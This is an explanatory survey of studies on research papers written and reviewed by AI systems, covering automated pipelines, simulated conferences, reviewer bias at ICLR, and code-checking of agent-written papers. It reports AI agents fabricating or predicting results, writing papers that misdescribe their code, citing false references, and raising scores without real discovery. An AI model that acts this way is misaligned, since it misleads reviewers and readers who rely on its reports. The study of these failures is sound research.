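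A machine-checked proof provides more assurance than any number of tests because it covers every possible input. The developer states a property in a formal language, and a proof checker verifies each step of the proof that the program has that property. The reviewer does not have to trust the model that wrote the proof, because the checker rejects faulty steps however convincing they look.

But the proof covers only the stated property. Suppose the shop's developer asks for a proof that no product appears twice. The sorting function has that property, and so does a function that always returns an empty list. A fuller specification would also require every viewed product to appear, in a stated order. If the model writes that specification, it may require ascending product numbers, and the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong behaviour. A person therefore still has to compare the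 specification with what the shop wanted, though the specification may be much shorter than the code.

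## Research papers written and reviewed by models

A computer science paper usually reports the results of running a program. Reviewers could check it much as they would check software, but most read only the manuscript, which can describe an experiment that nobody ran. Models can now write entire papers, and other models can review them.

### From an idea to an accepted paper

The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI, is a system that automates the whole process. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, describe its third version, which works in six steps:

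1. **Task.** A person writes a short research brief. Agents turn it into an experimental design, a starting program and an evaluation program that scores later versions.
2. **Idea.** An agent writes down a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, a plan, and criteria for a proper test.
3. **Experiment.** Another agent changes the program and runs it. A new version replaces the best one so far only if it works correctly and scores higher.
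4. **Follow-up.** The system runs versions for comparison, for instance with one new component removed.
5. **Paper.** An agent writes the manuscript and links its claims to the files that support them.
6. **Review and revision.** Automatic checks and an auditing agent look for claims that the data don't support, and the writer corrects them. A model reviewer then scores the finished paper.

The third step depends on a measurement, but an agent wrote the program that makes it, and other agents check that program against the brief. If all these agents misread the brief in the same way, the experiment and its score will contain the same mistake, as the code and tests for the online shop did. In the sixth step, the auditor and the final reviewer are both models.

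So far, people have made the decisions about publication. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the second version of the AI Scientist, a model selected which experiments to pursue, people chose the initial ideas and the manuscripts to submit, and the reviewers of a conference workshop accepted a paper. Because people picked the manuscripts, that acceptance is weak evidence of the quality of the system's average paper. A development version of the third system helped produce a paper that the ALIFE 2026 conference accepted, after limited human editing and checking.

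According to Lange and colleagues, CycleResearcher, another automated system, also uses automated review in its loop. When the writer aims for a model's approval, scores can rise faster than quality, as they did in self-refinement.

### A simulated conference

In October 2025, *LLM-REVal* simulated a conference in which models did all the reviewing and wrote half of the papers. It took 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, ten on each of ten topics, and had DeepSeek models write a new paper from the keywords of each one. DeepSeek-R1 then played three reviewers, who scored each paper twice; the authors, who replied between the two rounds; and the area chair, who weighed the reviews. A paper passed if its seven scores averaged at least 6 out of 10.

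| | Human papers | Model-written papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Beat the paper with the same keywords | 26% | 66% |
| Accepted | 49% | 78% |

The remaining 8% of pairs were ties. The averages differ by only 0.28 points, but this had a large effect on acceptance because so many papers scored close to 6.

To save time, the system that wrote the papers predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them. This gave the model-written papers an unusual advantage, because real experiments often give weak or untidy results, while a model can predict results that support its hypothesis. A reviewer who sees only the manuscript can't tell predicted results from real ones.

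A preference for DeepSeek's own models is unlikely to explain why DeepSeek-R1 rated the model-written papers higher than the human ones, because GPT-4o and a Gemini model did the same. On three of the topics, the difference was 0.26 points for DeepSeek-R1, 0.18 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for the Gemini model. Style may have contributed. When a model rephrased 40% of the text of human papers without changing the content, their average rating rose from 5.69 to 5.94.

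Human raters did not share the preference. Two people compared each of 15 pairs without knowing who had written which paper. Of their 30 verdicts, 17 favoured the human paper, 10 favoured the model-written one and 3 were ties. This is thin evidence, because a split of 17 to 10 could easily arise by chance. The researchers had also chosen the 15 pairs in which DeepSeek-R1 favoured the model's paper most strongly. It is most likely to have overrated the model's paper in those pairs, so people would probably disagree with it less often on a random sample. However, the researchers had removed the figures and appendices from the human papers to disguise them, which may have made those papers look worse.

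#### What revision achieved

DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the rejected papers in response to the reviews, and DeepSeek-R1 then reviewed the new versions. The average score rose from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 human papers and from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 model-written ones. All the model-written papers had passed after two revisions, while 5% of the human papers still failed after five, including one that ICLR had accepted. Human papers also tended to score lower the more their abstracts focused on risks, biases and failures.

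Some of the rise would probably have happened without any revision. These papers were chosen because DeepSeek-R1 had scored them low, and a second score tends to be less extreme than the first. Judges that weren't used to choose the papers gave the 22 model-written ones smaller increases: 0.19 points from Qwen3, 0.10 from GPT-4o and none from Gemini, compared with 0.30 from DeepSeek-R1.

Two of the researchers also saw improvements when they compared passages of the model-written papers before and after revision. They agreed that 81 of 174 issues (47%) had improved. The total is uncertain because the counts in the appendix add up to 194 issues, which would make the share 42%. Both totals exclude 56 issues that rewriting could not have solved, such as requests for new experiments. The comparison covered only issues the model reviewer had raised, so it could not reveal errors that the reviewer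 had missed or the revision had added.

### Reviews at real conferences

At real conferences, people more commonly use a model for part of a paper or review. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed over 125,000 paper-review pairs from the conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text came from a model, and counted a text as model-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. By this measure, about 3% of papers and 27% of reviews at ICLR 2025 were model-assisted.

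The average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025 seemed to show favouritism:

| | Unassisted review | Assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| Assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

Assisted reviews gave every kind of paper higher scores than unassisted reviews did, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for assisted papers than for unassisted ones (0.63 vs. 0.25). Adjusting for subject area barely changed this difference.

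#### How leniency can look like favouritism

Another possible explanation is that assisted reviews are lenient toward all weak papers, which would benefit assisted papers most. Unassisted reviewers rated assisted papers almost a full point lower (first column), so those papers were probably weaker on average.

Suppose weak papers get a 3 from unassisted reviewers and a 4 from assisted ones, and good papers get a 6 from both. If 30% of unassisted papers and 70% of assisted papers are weak, the four averages are:

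| | Unassisted review | Assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted paper | 5.1 | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| Assisted paper | 3.9 | 4.6 | 0.7 |

Assisted reviews now seem 0.4 points kinder to assisted papers, although no reviewer in the example pays any attention to who wrote the paper.

To see whether this happens in practice, Sharma and colleagues set aside one unassisted review of each paper as a measure of its quality. When that review gave a paper 3 or less, assisted reviews scored it about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the other unassisted reviews did. The gap nearly disappeared for better papers. Assisted papers made up 6.2% of the lowest-rated papers, compared with 2.2% of the highest-rated.

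However, these figures are too small to explain the whole 0.38. About 52% of the assisted papers in this comparison were in the lowest group, compared with 28% of the unassisted ones. Extra leniency of 0.45 points in that group alone would produce a difference of only about 0.1.

Most of the remaining difference seems to come from comparing different papers. The assisted papers that got assisted reviews may have been better than those that didn't. Sharma and colleagues removed this problem by comparing assisted and unassisted reviews of the same paper, for 10,945 papers. Assisted reviews gave assisted papers scores 0.340 points higher than unassisted reviews did, and gave unassisted papers scores 0.244 points higher. The difference between these two increases was 0.096, down from 0.38 in the comparison across papers. That is about what leniency to weak papers would produce, and it was no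 longer statistically significant (p = 0.058).

A small preference could still exist. Among papers of middling quality, an analysis that compared different papers found about 0.5 points of extra leniency toward assisted ones. The comparison within papers did not confirm this, with differences of +0.08 and −0.09 in the two middle groups, but those groups contained only 131 assisted papers. There was no clear extra leniency among accepted papers either, though this is a weaker test because those papers were accepted for their high ratings, which leaves less room for differences.

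#### Reviews written entirely by a model

A person still chooses the rating in an assisted review, so Sharma and colleagues tested what a model would do alone by having GPT-4o review 540 papers from ICLR 2025. Its ratings exceeded the human ratings by 2.25 points on model-assisted papers and by 1.62 on unassisted ones, an apparent extra leniency of 0.63 points toward assisted papers.

But GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality. People had rated the assisted papers lower, so with the averages in the first table, a reviewer that gave every paper 6.5 would appear to favour them by 0.97 points. The measured figure is smaller, so it is not a sign of favouritism. A conference that relied on such reviews would still have trouble telling good papers from bad ones.

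Some area chairs also use models when they recommend acceptance or rejection. At ICLR 2025, about 49% of area chairs' summaries showed signs of model assistance. Among papers with similar ratings, those with assisted summaries had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. Area chairs don't seem to be copying a model's verdict, though. When GPT-4o wrote the summaries for 230 papers itself, it recommended accepting 44, while the conference had accepted 107. Area chairs may be more likely to use models when they are recommending acceptance.

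In *LLM-REVal*, DeepSeek-R1 ranked the model-written papers first. Leniency to weak papers does not explain this ranking, because it can lift a weak paper to the level of a better one but not above it. The model-written papers' predicted results or style may explain it. Laurito and colleagues had also found that models favoured machine-written abstracts, but the people in their study did too.

### Papers about experiments that nobody ran

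That simulation used predicted results as a shortcut, whereas *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used invented results to test whether model reviewers would accept unsound papers. GPT-5 wrote the papers, and three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed them.

The researchers set the pass mark using 200 real ICLR submissions. With a mark chosen to roughly match the conference's acceptance rate (32%), the reviewers accepted between 32% and 67% of the invented papers, depending on how GPT-5 had written them, so invented papers did at least about as well as real ones. With a slightly lower mark, the reviewers accepted between 49% and 82% of the invented papers.

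Reviewers sometimes noticed a problem with a paper and still gave it a passing score. When o3 raised a concern about a paper's integrity, it gave that paper a passing score in 26% to 52% of cases.

Telling the reviewers to look for fabrication did not solve the problem. On a set of 50 real and 50 invented papers, the share that drew a concern from at least one reviewer rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. The best detector, o3, classified 67% of the papers correctly, where guessing would give 50%. It caught 82% of the invented papers but also flagged 45% of the real ones. The other two models performed at or only slightly above chance.

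All the models came from one company, so shared blind spots may have contributed. The more basic difficulty is that a manuscript contains little evidence of whether its experiments ran. Human reviewers would face the same difficulty, and the study did not include any for comparison.

### When reviewers can open the files

Reviewers should catch such papers more easily when they can see the code and results. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews with and without this access in an experiment called ResearchArena. Three coding agents, Codex (running GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Opus 4.6) and Kimi Code (K2.5), each wrote three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science, for a total of 117. A reviewing tool from Stanford scored each paper from the manuscript alone. The three agents then reviewed every paper with its code and logs, and two of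 the researchers inspected each one by hand.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper did not match its files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too little experimental evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |

When the reviewing tool saw only the manuscripts, Claude Code's papers matched the average human submission to ICLR 2025, which the tool scored at 5.42. When the tool could also see the files, all three scores fell, and Claude Code's lead over Codex nearly disappeared. Codex had run modest experiments and mostly reported them accurately, which a reader could not have known from the manuscript. The researchers judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a leading conference.

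The match with human papers meant little, because the Stanford tool scored accepted and rejected human papers almost the same. Accepted papers averaged 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points. Human reviewers' scores differed by 1.52 points, though part of that gap exists because the conference used those scores to decide which papers to accept. The text of the tool's reviews was also less favourable than its scores. When the researchers read each review and labelled it as an acceptance or a rejection, 41% of Claude Code's papers passed, compared with about 60% for a typical mix of human submissions.

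Access to the files may not account for the whole drop, because the two sets of scores came from different reviewers. Having the three agents also review the manuscripts alone would have shown how much of the drop was due to the files. Zhang and colleagues did not review any human papers with their code and logs either, and those scores might have fallen as well. Self-preference can't explain the drop, since a third of the reviews with files came from the agent that had written the paper, and any self-preference should have raised those scores.

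#### Correct numbers from the wrong method

Reproducing a paper's numbers does not show that the paper describes its code accurately. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 188 projects released by research agents. They could not check 92, mostly because data or trained models were missing. They reproduced the reported numbers for 33 of the other 96, but in 8 of those 33 the code did not match the paper. One paper, for example, credited an improvement to one method, but its code used another.

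A model with access to the files can also raise many false alarms. The researchers inspected the 96 projects themselves and found a mismatch between paper and code in 28. Codex found 19 of these but wrongly flagged 47 of the other 68 projects. A system that Shen and colleagues built on the same model, GPT-5.4, found 23 and wrongly flagged 16. Their system first listed each claim in the paper and then looked for the code behind it, which seems to have helped more than access alone.

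*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes making this kind of inspection standard. Authors would submit code, data and a short list of claims, and the conference would control how the text for reviewers is written. That would prevent authors from presenting weak results persuasively. But if the conference used a model to write the text, that model's mistakes could mislead every reviewer.

### Checks outside the loop

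A check is independent of the loop if its result doesn't depend on whether a model finds the paper convincing. Many automated systems don't release what such checks require. Ding and colleagues found that, of 24 systems, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% report any check that their ideas are new, though this figure is less certain because the two people who classified the systems agreed less often on this point.

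Rerunning an experiment can show that the reported numbers did not come from the code, but it can't show that the code tests the right thing. In 7 of the projects that Shen and colleagues examined, information from the test data had leaked into the training or tuning of the model. A rerun would reproduce both the leak and the inflated score.

Raw data lets someone else repeat the analysis with their own program, so an error in the original code need not carry over. To detect a leak or an overfitted result, a reviewer needs data that the research agent has never used. He et al. argue that the agent should not have access to such data while it searches, because an agent that repeatedly sees the final score can learn to raise it without making a discovery. They cite an analysis of machine-learning competitions in which agents submitted the solution that had scored best on their own validation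 data. The agents would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they had submitted the solution that did best on the hidden test. Some of that gap is due to hindsight, since nobody could have known in advance which solution would do best.

Physical measurements can play the same role, as long as someone interprets them correctly. Ding and colleagues give the example of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of new compounds. Other researchers later questioned whether it had identified them correctly.

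Formal proof is the strictest check, but it covers only claims that can be stated mathematically. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) rank formal verifiers highest, as Ding and colleagues do, but point out that none of the checks in their ranking can determine which questions are worth answering. A system could therefore produce many valid proofs of results that nobody needs.

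Expert readers can address that question and also catch a test that doesn't measure what the paper claims. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), agents designed and ran tests of claims in research papers, and other agents reviewed the designs. The agents found two errors, which the affected papers' authors confirmed. That confirmation was the only human review of any finding in the study.

Experts also need more than the manuscript, because a specialist can tell from the text whether a method makes sense but not whether anyone carried it out. In *LLM-REVal*, a third of the human verdicts went to papers whose results a model had predicted.
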